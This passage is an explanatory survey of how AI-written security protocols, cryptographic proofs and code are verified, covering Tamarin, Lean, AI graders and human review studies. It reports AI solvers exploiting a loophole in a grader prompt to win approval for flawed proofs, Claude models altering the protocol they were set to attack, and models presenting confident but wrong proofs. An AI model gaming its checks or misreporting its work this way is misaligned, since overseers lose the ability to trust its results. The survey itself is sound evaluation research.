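The Claude models also kept trying to repair the protocol they were supposed to attack. A proof about the repaired version would not apply to the original, just as Paulson's proof with real encryption did not apply to the exclusive-or version. Curaba's group planned to guard against such errors by translating each attack back and replaying it against the original protocol. That tool was unfinished, so people evaluated the results by hand.

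*MASTA* needs no human help. One AI agent writes the protocol's rules, another writes the security claims, and a third reads Tamarin's results and decides which agent should act next. After each new rule, the system runs an executability check and revises the rule if an honest run can no longer finish.

The researchers tested MASTA on 10 protocols and 139 variants, of which 38 contained a planted flaw. They counted a flaw as detected if Tamarin refuted at least one of the claims that the flaw should break. MASTA, which used the model Qwen 3.5-plus, detected every planted flaw. Three general coding agents scored between 75% (Claude Code with Opus 4.7) and 96% (Codex with GPT-5.5).

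The perfect score is less reassuring given the results for the 10 unmodified protocols, where MASTA averaged 0.57, slightly below Claude Code's 0.59. For these protocols, the researchers compared Tamarin's verdicts on the generated models with its verdicts on expert reference models, and reduced the score for suspiciously short proofs. If Tamarin proved a claim in both models but took 5 steps for the generated model and 50 for the reference, the claim scored 0.1 instead of 1.

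This average mixes wrong verdicts with short proofs, and a short proof may come from a compact, sound model. It still shows that MASTA's models often differed from the experts' in ways that may matter. The detection score can miss such errors, because a bad model that refuted every claim would also "detect" every planted flaw.

*Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling* describes a system in which a language model fills in a structured summary of a protocol, including its messages, checks and attacker powers. A person reviews the summary, and the system then generates a Tamarin model from it. In tests on 18 protocols, most of them well known, Tamarin accepted all 18 models from GPT-5.5, and 14 gave every expected result, whether a proof or a known attack. Tamarin also accepted all 18 models from DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only 9 gave the expected results.

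A model can give the expected result without being faithful to the protocol. The Protocol IR study compared GPT-5.5's models with hand-written ones, using a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both omissions and additions. The average was 0.71 for where values come from, 0.66 for cryptographic operations, 0.56 for message structure and lowest, at 0.48, for the checks a party makes before trusting a value. Missing checks were also the problem in Cloudflare's library, Bitchat and the onboarding system. Two sound models can differ in structure, though, so a low score is only a reason to look more closely.

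The researchers did look more closely at several models, and some of the differences were serious. In GPT-5.5's model of EDHOC, a protocol for agreeing on keys, a single process constructed both parties' messages and then verified a signature it had just made. No message arrived from the network in between, so the attacker had no chance to replace it. In its model of SSH, which people use to log in to remote computers, the server's own values later appeared as if the other party had sent them. The model also left out the user's signed login response and the server's final check of it. Both models were among the 14 that gave the expected results, so fewer than 14 models can be faithful.

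For Needham-Schroeder, GPT-5.5 preserved the three encrypted messages but changed the threat model. The hand-written version allows repeated sessions among honest users and lets the attacker compromise their keys. GPT-5.5's version left these out and gave the attacker one private key. It still produced the expected results, but a proof from such a model would cover fewer attacks.

Human review of the summaries caught little of this. The researchers judged 99.96% of GPT-5.5's entries acceptable and made only 12 corrections across the 18 protocols. But this percentage covers only what GPT-5.5 wrote, so omitting an attacker power could not lower it. Some errors may also have entered later, when the system turned the summaries into Tamarin models.

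Another case in the same study shows how much the result depends on which claim the tool is given. In GitHub Actions, a service that automatically builds and releases software, one run may produce a file that a later, more privileged step uses. If that step selects the file by name alone, an attacker can substitute a file from another run. A stricter policy accepts only a file from the run that triggered the step.

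Tamarin proved that the stricter policy blocks the substitution, but it also found that a file could still reach the privileged step if the triggering run came from a fork, a copy of the project that an outsider controls. Only a third policy, which also checks the project and branch, blocked this attack. The researchers then ran an executability check to confirm that a legitimate release could still go through, because a policy that rejected every file would have satisfied the same security claims.

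## Proofs in prose and proofs checked by machine

Dafny and Tamarin check every step of a proof, but most security proofs in cryptography are still written in mathematical prose. A person, or now possibly another language model, has to read them and judge whether each step follows.

### What a security proof establishes

For almost all practical encryption, nobody knows how to prove that no efficient attack exists. Cryptographers instead prove that a scheme is secure if some well-studied problem is hard. The usual method is a reduction. The cryptographer supposes that an attacker can break the scheme and uses that attacker as a component of an algorithm that solves the hard problem. If the problem is hard, no such attacker exists.

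In *AICrypto*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language models an exam question that asks for a proof that no single h is a hardcore bit for every one-way function. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The standard candidate is the multiplication of two large primes, because no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes efficiently from their product. A hardcore bit of a function f is a yes-or-no fact h(x) about the input x. It is easy to compute from x, but someone who sees only f(x) cannot guess it noticeably better than by tossing a coin.

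For any given h, take a one-way function g and define f(x) = (g(x), h(x)). Since f reveals h(x), h is not a hardcore bit of f. This matters only if f is still one-way, and proving that takes a reduction:

1. Suppose an attacker A can reverse f with probability ε.
2. Build an algorithm B that tries to reverse g. It receives y = g(x) for an unknown x, picks a bit b at random, and gives (y, b) to A.
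3. With probability 1/2, b equals h(x). A then has a genuine output of f, and finds a matching input with probability ε.
4. B therefore reverses g with probability at least ε/2.

Because g is one-way, ε/2 must be negligible, and so must ε.

The marking scheme gives two points for the definition of f, one for building B, one for B's success probability, and one for showing that f reveals h(x). An answer that defines f correctly and adds that it is "clearly" one-way would look nearly finished but lose two of the five points.

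Even a complete reduction proves security only against the attacker described in its definition of security. If that attacker can read messages but not alter them, the proof can hold for the unauthenticated encryption described earlier, in which anyone can flip a bit without being detected.

### Models in a cryptography exam

The AICrypto benchmark, which first appeared in July 2025, has 30 proof problems taken from the assignments and exams of university cryptography courses. The problems had never been online. Each of 17 models attempted the full set three times, and its best total counted as its score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.4% and OpenAI's o3, at its high reasoning setting, scored 82.9%. Nine of the 17 models scored below 60%.

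The human score was 94.0%, but this was the average of the five best results on each exam or assignment, so the study compared the best students with each model's best run. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did the grading, using a marking scheme and a reference solution for every problem. On 306 answers that people had also graded, the AI graders' scores had a correlation of 0.90 with those of the human graders. The AI graders therefore ranked answers well, but they may still have been too lenient, because adding half a point to every score would leave the correlation unchanged.

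The models are all from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are little evidence of what current models can do. Anthropic's Claude has since produced research results on lattice problems, the basis of much of the encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) judged that some of these results strengthen the theoretical foundation of one family of these encryption systems. Published successes don't give an error rate, though, and the exam errors are still useful examples of what a bad proof can look like.

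One problem required a new one-way function, which must be easy to compute and hard to reverse. Several models took a one-way function G, proposed its inverse, F(x) = G⁻¹(x), and wrote that it met this definition. F fails both parts of it. If G multiplies two large primes, for example, computing F means factoring the product, which is hard, while reversing F takes only a multiplication.

Another problem involved pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. Several models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, offered constructions such as writing the seed twice, which turns 0110 into 01100110. Anyone can detect this by comparing the two halves, which always match. With a 128-bit seed, the halves of a random string of the same length as the output would match only once in 2¹²⁸ cases.

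Applying the definition is enough to show that these two answers are wrong, but incomplete proofs are harder to spot. On one problem, 15 of the 17 models designed a correct public-key encryption scheme, but none gave a complete proof of its security. DeepSeek-R1's proof covered only one-bit messages because it left out the hybrid argument, the step that extends security from one bit to many. This argument changes one k-bit message into another, one bit at a time. An attacker who can tell the encryptions of the two messages apart with advantage ε can also tell some neighbouring pair in this chain apart with advantage at least ε/k, which breaks the encryption of a single bit.

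Wang and Liu's group suggest that models may mostly imitate the form of proofs without understanding terms such as "one-way function". This explanation fits the inverse function well but seems too strong for models that earned more than 80% of the points.

### How a wrong proof satisfies its grader

Many AI systems for mathematics pair a solver with a grader. The solver writes a proof, the grader lists its mistakes, and the solver revises it until the grader accepts it. The two are often copies of the same model. This design rests on the reasonable assumption that checking a proof is easier than finding one.

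*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure it calls a Cognitive Well, in which repeated revision ends in a proof that is wrong, sometimes completely, but that both the solver and the grader consider basically correct. Dang and colleagues suspect that the revision itself is the cause, because each round removes what the grader objected to, and the mistakes that survive tend to be those it cannot detect.

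One of their examples is a pipeline by Huang and Yang, which accepted a proof only after five separate calls to its grader had approved it. Another group had tested this pipeline on 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. For 28 of them, it produced a proof that its own grader gave full marks five times, but a separate grader with access to a human solution rated most of these proofs completely wrong.

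Those figures are partly due to a badly written grader prompt. Dang's group found that the solver was exploiting a logical loophole in it. In their own run of the pipeline, they saw only one false approval. That answer included the sentence "I have not found a complete solution", along with claims of two partial results and a note that the final step was missing. The grader probably approved it because it found no false statements, even though the proof was incomplete.

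Even a fairly strict grader becomes unreliable when a solver can retry. Dang and colleagues built one that wrongly approved 17.2% of flawed proofs (those that human graders gave at most 5 points out of 7). If a solver submits ten flawed proofs, and each has an independent 17.2% chance of approval, the chance that at least one gets through is about 85%. Requiring three approvals per proof, as their pipeline does, would reduce that chance to about 5% if the three gradings were independent. The gradings aren't independent, because the same model reads the same proof each time and is likely to miss the same mistake.

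As a remedy, the system states the doubtful step as a separate conjecture and asks fresh copies of the model to prove it and to prove its negation, without showing them the original argument. A proof of the negation shows the solver that its approach cannot work. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full system scored 55% on the same 30 problems, compared with 34.3% for a version without this stage but with the same compute budget.

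The score rose to 87.6% with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $9 per problem. An automatic grader assigned that score, and on a separate test it had approved 31.7% of flawed proofs even when given a reference solution. But human experts who graded two runs with earlier Gemini models largely agreed with the grader's scores, so probably much of the improvement is real.

Dang and colleagues also found that their pipeline worked better with a strict grader than with a more lenient version, even though the strict grader assigned the right score category only 28.1% of the time and the lenient one did so 49.8% of the time. Rejecting a good proof adds another round of work, whereas approving a bad one ends the search. The case for strictness is stronger for security proofs because people may go on to use the scheme.

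### How often AI graders approve flawed proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest set of expert judgements. Five models wrote proofs for 272 university-level problems, and 48 people with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours grading them. Seven AI judges then graded the same proofs. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, which allowed minor gaps in presentation.

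| Grader | Passed, of all proofs | Passed, of proofs the experts failed |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | – |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

The experts rejected 32.3% of the proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro, the best judge, approved 38.0% of those, or about 12% of all proofs. About one in six of its approvals was therefore wrong, compared with more than one in four for Llama 4 Maverick.

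The first column is misleading on its own. DeepSeek-V3 had the overall pass rate closest to the experts', partly because it failed 12.3% of the proofs they passed, which offset many of its false approvals.

Two of the AI judges, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, gave slightly higher scores to proofs with denser LaTeX, the code used to typeset formulas. The correlations were 0.17 and 0.16, so the density of formulas accounts for less than 3% of the variation in scores. Gonzalez and colleagues found no such correlation for GPT-5.2 Pro. GPT-5.2 Pro's agreement with the experts was nearly the same under two marking schemes, so stricter instructions didn't help it much.

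Whether the grader has the answer matters much more. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts grade 435 AI-written proofs of competition problems from 0 to 7, and tested six models as graders. Given only the problem and the proof, all six were too generous, by 0.9 to 2.6 points on average. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, o3's average excess fell from 0.9 points to almost zero. The best design, ProofGrader, also combined several gradings of each proof, and its scores differed from the experts' by 0.926 points on average.

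A new encryption scheme has no reference solution, so the generous scores are more relevant to cryptography. Even a small average error can hide a fatal mistake, because one wrong step may lose a competition proof only a point or two but make a security proof worthless. However, neither study tested security proofs, and the graders are older than today's best models.

### Machine-checked proofs and their statements

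A machine check removes the need for this kind of judgement. Lean is a programming language for both software and mathematics. Its kernel, a small program, checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic, so a grader's preference for dense notation doesn't affect the result.

AI-written Lean proofs settled several major open problems in 2026. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. Nobody could have read the proof in a day, but *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it the next day.

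They could do so because Alpöge proved a formal statement that was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined it carefully. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added it. The communities wrote a separate file that contained only this statement and depended only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

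The definitions behind the statement also had to be correct. If the proof's files had redefined zeta as a function with no zeros, the hypothesis would have been trivially true, because there would have been no zeros for it to apply to. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, therefore checked that all 8,322 compiled Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

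One of the two matching tools was comparator. A person the reader trusts writes the statement in a "challenge" file, and somebody else supplies the proof. According to the tool's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, comparator guarantees three things about each theorem it accepts:

- It has the same statement as in the challenge file.
- It uses only the axioms (statements accepted without proof) that the challenge permits.
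- Lean's kernel accepts its proof.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows why the list of axioms matters. Its "proof" is a few lines of code that received Lean's usual check marks. The code used a text operation for which Lean's logic and its compiled code gave different answers, creating a contradiction from which anything can be proved. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's list of axioms for the theorem included an extra one that amounted to trusting the compiler. Comparator would reject such a proof unless the challenge permitted that axiom. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

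Lean's developers also repaired several soundness bugs in the kernel itself during 2026. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) records a fix for one that let a malicious proof of a false statement past comparator. Independent checkers are a second line of defence against such bugs.

No checker can verify that the challenge file states what its author meant. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists a mistaken or misleading statement among the problems that remain after comparator and external checkers have accepted a proof. It also classes unreviewed AI-written proofs with malicious ones, which seems sensible because a model that searches long enough for anything the checker will accept may find a loophole without any intent to deceive.

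### When the author also writes the statement

Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says, even though no one has proved it. A compression program or a new protocol has no such agreed statement, so whoever writes the proof often writes the statement too, and can make it too weak. They also decide which parts of the system the proof covers. The verification boundary is the line between what a machine-checked proof covers and what is trusted without proof.

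The best-documented AI-written example is lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, describes in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* how Claude wrote the program in Lean and proved theorems about it with minimal human guidance. The main theorem says that for any data smaller than one gigabyte:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

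This guarantee is useful because it means compression never loses anything. But a program that copied its input unchanged in both directions would also satisfy it. The guarantee also doesn't cover what decompress does with a file that compress did not make, which is what an attacker would send. Claude's version was a real compressor that passed zlib's existing tests, and Claude also proved other properties of it.

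In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan tested the program by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of damaged or unusual inputs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* explains that he first removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent running the tests would not learn that the code was verified and give up. After about 105 million runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified application code, but it had found two bugs elsewhere.

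One flaw was in the code that reads archive headers. A header gives the size of the compressed file, and the program tried to reserve that much memory without comparing the number with the actual file size. A tiny archive with an enormous size in its header therefore crashed the program. The ordinary unzip program makes this comparison. The program's main attraction was its proofs, but no theorem covered the header reader, where Claude had made the well-known mistake of trusting an unchecked number from an input file.

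The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program needs to run. To reserve memory for n bytes of data, the runtime added 24 bytes of its own. Computers store such sums in a fixed number of bits, so a sum that is too large wraps around to a small one. With 8-bit numbers, which stop at 255, 250 + 24 gives 18. For a large enough n, the runtime reserved a few bytes and then wrote far more than would fit. This is a textbook integer overflow, and it affected every version of Lean at the time. Gopinathan reported it, and a fix was pending when he wrote.

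He concludes that verification worked where Claude had applied it, and the location of both bugs supports him. The absence of memory errors is weaker evidence for the theorems than it may seem, because Lean prevents most such errors even in programs with no proofs. The agent also credited Lean's type system for the result, without knowing that any proofs existed.

De Moura argues that trying to prove a program correct exposes wrong assumptions, because the proof fails. This is true when the assumption conflicts with the code. But a statement that is too weak is easier to prove, and a module without theorems has no proof that could fail. He does recognise that writing specifications will become the main engineering work, and that somebody has to decide what "correct" means.

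Even a correct theorem about cryptography may need expert interpretation. Anthropic's lattice results included a new quantum attack on the kind of problem behind two US encryption standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group explained that the attack is asymptotic, meaning that it shows how the difficulty grows as keys get larger. At the sizes in the current standards, it needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far out of reach. Someone who read only the theorem could easily have thought the standards were broken.

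### Verified cryptography written by people

The same problems occur in libraries that human specialists wrote. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities that formal verification missed in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from the company Cryspen.

Nine were in unverified code. One concerned the order in which different machines store the bytes of a number and caused real decryption failures in the part of the messaging app Signal that protects against quantum computers. Another was a missing mandatory check in X25519, the key agreement method that Bitchat also used. In a third, a counter overflowed and the program reused a nonce. At least the last two are known flaws.

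The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs. Three were a wrong constant, a missing conversion step and a false proof about how the library turns data into bytes. The fourth was an incorrect specification of multiplication, which other proofs used as an axiom. The running code may still be correct despite an error of this kind, but the proofs no longer give a reason to believe it is.

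Cryspen's Karthikeyan Bhargavan had defended the company's approach in February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" of libcrux so far, and that the recent bugs were in a fallback routine and an unverified wrapper. He said that Cryspen documents which modules it has verified, and that the proofs also depend on unverified compilers and system libraries.

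The two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. Bhargavan doesn't mention Kobeissi, and he wrote four months before the June revision of *Verification Theatre*, which raised the total to thirteen bugs and placed at least four of them inside the verification boundary. His statement therefore can't be an answer to those four. The two writers also use different definitions, because Kobeissi counts mistakes in specifications and proofs as failures of verification, while Bhargavan was writing about verified code.

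Bhargavan's own experience shows that specifications can be wrong. He also worked on HACL*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified source, whose code runs in Firefox and Linux. Twice in nine years, its developers found bugs in the specifications they had verified the code against, and had to change both the code and the proofs. More often, users found bugs in the small unverified parts, such as the code that handles byte order.

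That is a good record for a library of this size, and neither author argues against verification. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, and attributes the differences between the projects to whether they document the boundary, state the scope of their claims clearly, and rerun the proofs automatically when the code changes. Bhargavan says Cryspen already reruns its proofs before accepting any change, and had begun rewriting its documentation that week to describe its guarantees more precisely.

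## What human reviewers catch and why polish misleads them

Even with machine checking, a person still has to judge the specification, the threat model and everything outside the verification boundary. Most of the evidence about how well people do this comes from programmers who use AI assistants and review code whenever they decide whether to keep a suggestion.

### Two early experiments

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, mostly students, up to two hours for five security-related tasks. They randomly gave 33 of them access to an assistant based on Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, while the other 14 worked without it. Both groups could search the web. The table shows the share of answers that were fully secure.

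| Task | With assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write out a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

In the signing task, the assistant often suggested libraries whose documentation warned that they were insecure. One participant received such code, added a missing import, wrote some tests, and submitted it once the tests passed.

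The evidence that the assistant made code less secure is weaker than the abstract suggests. The comparison group had only 14 people, so each person accounts for about seven percentage points of its results. When Perry's group controlled for experience and corrected for testing several tasks, the assistant had no statistically significant effect on any single task. For all five tasks together, the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

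The result on confidence is more relevant to review. On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. In the encryption task, people with insecure answers rated their security at 3.5 on average if they had used the assistant and 2.0 if they had not. People with secure answers trusted the assistant less than those with insecure answers did. One participant said they trusted it because "it used library functions", although choosing the wrong library was a common mistake.

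*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found a smaller effect. In the study, 58 students had two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list program in C, working at home. Half of them received suggestions from a weaker version of Codex. The researchers then counted severe weaknesses, meaning those on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous.

They tested whether they could rule out that the assisted students had over 10% more severe weaknesses per line of code. They could for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly could not for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06), although the assisted group's average was 22% lower. In the assisted group, 63% of the bugs were in code the students had written themselves, and 36% were in suggestions they had accepted.

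The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. In most of Perry's tasks, security depended on one or two decisions, such as which library to use, and the assistant could get these wrong for everyone who used it. Sandoval's students had to manage memory by hand in C, where people make many mistakes without help. The students' functions that passed the tests averaged 2.14 severe weaknesses without the assistant and 2.24 with it. Perry's C task also showed no clear harm.

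The studies also used different measures. Sandoval and colleagues counted weaknesses per line, and the assisted students wrote longer programs (281 lines on average, compared with 248), which lowers their rate. Perry's group counted secure answers, so one serious mistake was enough for an answer to fail.

### What people notice in newer AI-written code

Programmers using newer assistants are not noticeably better at seeing these flaws. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, which the section on protocols used for its OAuth results, tested 44 professional developers. Each did one task with Copilot and one without. One task was the Google login, and the other was to open a connection protected by TLS, the standard that secures web traffic. The researchers told everyone that they would assess security.

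None of the programs was fully secure. In the TLS task, for example, nobody checked that the server's certificate named the intended server. Yet when asked whether they had solved each task securely, participants said no in only 11 of 88 cases. The count was 3 of 44 with Copilot and 8 of 44 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some participants without Copilot also had an obvious reason for doubt, because only 10 of 22 got the login to work, compared with 20 of 22 with Copilot.

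Only two developers deliberately raised security with Copilot. One asked for a security review of a working login and received several recommendations, including one about storing credentials safely. The developer finished the task without acting on them.

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 software engineers about security and then watched 14 of them work with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Although the engineers had just discussed security, none mentioned it in their first request to the model. Two of the 14 caught a security problem that the task had not pointed out.

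One of the two noticed that Gemini's code for updating a user's profile took the user's ID from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The onboarding system that Sygnia tested had the same flaw. The other asked Gemini whether any security concerns remained, and its answer included some that he had not considered. So only one person found a flaw by reading the code. Years of experience did not predict who would succeed, but a sample of 14 would be unlikely to reveal such a link. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate of 2 in 14 runs from about 2% to 43%.

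Neither study shows how well a specialist would review a finished draft, given enough time. No published experiment seems to have given security experts AI-written protocols or security proofs with planted flaws and counted how many they found. The studies of AI graders in the last section can't fill this gap because they treated the experts' verdicts as correct.

For mathematical proofs, there is at least some evidence of what experts can find. In *IMProofBench* (2025), human graders judged that 10% of the models' solutions to research-level problems contained fundamental misunderstandings. The models' output almost never indicated that they were stuck, and tended instead to present a convincing but incorrect proof. Those models are now old. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examined assessments of ten recent advances and found no confirmed substantive error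 that still stood, although some gaps remained unresolved. After one correction during the audit, it also concluded that human reviewers' judgements must stay open to revision.

### Why a polished draft is persuasive

Before AI assistants, polish was evidence that a document had been written with care. Suppose that half of all drafts are written carefully, and that 80% of those look polished but only 20% of the careless ones do. A polished draft then has an 80% chance of having been written carefully. If AI makes 95% of both kinds look polished, that chance falls to 50%. A reviewer who hasn't adjusted for this will trust polished drafts too much.

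*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) provides the best experimental evidence that presentation matters. Participants examined four real vulnerabilities and chose between two plausible fixes for each, without knowing that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written the fixes. Apart from correctness, they favoured fixes that clearly explained how they removed the vulnerability, kept the program's existing functions, and looked easy to install.

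It is reasonable for reviewers to prefer a clear explanation, since it gives them something to check. This becomes a mistake only if they accept the explanation instead of checking it, and the reported results do not establish that they did. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) also found an association between how AI agents describe their changes and how reviewers respond. That study was observational, and well-organised descriptions may simply accompany easier changes or better code. A direct test would compare reviews of the same flawed draft with a polished description and with a plain one, and nobody appears to have done this for protocols or proofs.

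Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said that they initially trusted changes less when AI had written them, and that their own reasoning mattered more than tests or explanations in deciding whether to approve them. But these are self-reports. Bappy's engineers also said that AI output needed checking, and one warned that code can look correct and still be insecure.

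### Minutes to write, hours to refute

A careful review takes much longer than generating the draft. Sandoval and colleagues found automatic tools too unreliable for their purpose, so three of them read all 58 students' programs and five written by Codex alone. This took 66 person-hours, or just over an hour per program, even though the student programs averaged fewer than 300 lines. The reviewers already knew what every function was supposed to do. A new protocol takes longer to review because the reader must first work out what security it is meant to provide and against which attackers.

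If a draft takes 15 minutes to generate and two hours to refute, one person producing drafts can keep eight reviewers busy. Omissions take especially long to find because there is no false statement on the page to spot, and the reviewer has to look everywhere the missing check could be.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops standards such as TLS and OAuth, depends on volunteers for this kind of reading. In February 2026, Nick Hilliard started a thread on its mailing list called *AI slop "contributions" to IETF working groups*. He described badly thought-out emails that looked pasted from a language model, followed by strangely polite messages that either acknowledged the mistakes or denied them. His main concern was that a model can reply within seconds, while people need time and thought to review complex, specialist documents, and he expected this to exhaust them.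 Moriarty (2026) replied that she tells her students she cannot be the first person to read their assignments, because unchecked AI-written work usually takes her significantly longer to read.

These complaints are from individuals, and nobody in the thread counted the messages or measured the time. Hilliard objected to only some uses of AI, and he thought it was helpful for people who find English difficult.

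Six months later, *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (Farrell and Feng, 2026) examined the problem from both sides. Farrell and Feng started writing it after one person explained on an IETF list that AI had helped him express his own ideas, and a reader who had recognised the style stopped engaging. Stephen Farrell, who wrote the reader's side, lists warning signs such as excessive praise, long blocks of text, and never asking what other people meant. He argues that a reader who cannot tell whether a person is behind a message can only treat it as spam.

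Chong Feng, who is not a native English speaker, wrote the other side. He reads the original messages and decides what he thinks before having an AI draft the English. He then checks whether the draft says what he meant, and often corrects it because the AI hedges where he wanted to take a firm position.

A certain kind of polish already makes experienced readers like Farrell less trusting. This defence is crude because it also penalises people like Feng and will stop working if models lose these habits. The two authors disagree about whether that change would be good or bad.

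They recommend that people form a position before using AI, check that the output matches it, and be open about how they work. They also think it should be acceptable to ask senders about their use of AI. They call these suggestions extremely tentative, but they are more confident that the IETF needs guidelines. Their draft covers emails, slides and similar discussion. It deliberately excludes the text of proposed standards, where a flaw would do the most damage.

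### Why few reverts do not mean few flaws

The strongest evidence against a crisis comes from a company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 code changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company attributed about 90% of its changes to AI. Yet the share of changes that reversed earlier ones declined slightly.

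Over the same period, the share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

There were 3.1 times as many changes as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the lower share of changes with comments doesn't mean that reviewers became lazier. If 21% of the changes received comments, people commented on about 1.7 times as many as before. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many without comment. An approval without comment may follow a careful reading, but the record doesn't show whether it did.

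AI-written changes got at least as much attention as other changes from the same author in the same month, with about 9% more human comments and about 20% more time from first review to acceptance.

Low revert rates suggest that few changes have faults people notice, such as a page that stops loading, but they are weak evidence about hidden security flaws, because a team reverses a change only after somebody has found something wrong with it. A missing check causes no trouble for honest users, and the flaw in Needham and Schroeder's protocol went unnoticed for seventeen years. Even when a team finds a flaw, it may add the missing check instead of reversing the change, as Cloudflare did with its OAuth library.

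A team's revert rate can stay constant while it misses more flaws. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes, 50 of them flawed, and notices and reverses 20, for a revert rate of 2%. Later it makes 2,000 changes, 200 of them flawed, and reverses 40. The revert rate is still 2%, but the share of flawed changes has doubled and the team misses 160 flaws instead of 30.

He and colleagues recognise most of this. They found no increase in bug fixes within 7 or 14 days of an AI-written change, but they describe that measure as coarse and conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with unlimited access to the tools and many new projects.

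*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Another person reviewed about 80% of changes without detectable AI use, and the rate for changes with AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. Compared with all changes in early 2024, reviewers by June 2026 wrote 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes and 46% as many on other changes, so most of the decline affected both kinds. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes that people made with AI closed without any explicit review.

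Some evidence points towards more scrutiny. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. Both findings can be true if many AI-written changes get no review and the rest need more of it.

### Review practices and their evidence

**Disclosure of AI use** has been proposed, but nobody seems to have tested whether it helps find flaws. In the IETF thread, Bob Hinden favoured requiring it for draft standards but not for emails. Brian Carpenter suggested using the submission form to ask authors whether they had used AI and whether they had personally verified its output. Levine (2026) objected that people who submit the worst AI-written drafts "will lie about it". He expected that some would not know enough English to follow the rules and that others would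 have a reason to hide their use of AI, such as an employer's bonus for getting a standard published. He still thought the IETF could ask, as long as it prepared for people to ignore the rule. Michaelson (2026) asked what should happen if a breach came to light just before publication, since delaying or rejecting a document would need careful rules and probably an appeals process.

Carpenter's second question is more useful, because knowing that AI wrote a draft does not show what is wrong with it. Cloudflare announced Claude's role in its OAuth library, and the flaws still got through. A contributor to the forum thread *Ethereum Cryptography and AI slop* argued that a cryptographic proposal without any security analysis is worthless whoever wrote it, and that rejecting all work that involved AI also discards careful work.

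The same contributor recommended **making authors explain their work** by asking them a hard question and seeing if they can answer it without the tool. Nobody seems to have tested this as a way of finding flaws either. It should make careless submissions take more effort, because authors would have to learn what their drafts contain, and so reduce the imbalance that Hilliard described.

Such questioning protects less well against known flaws, because an author can understand a design and still leave something out. Needham could certainly have explained his protocol, and the developer of Cloudflare's library knew about the check it lacked.

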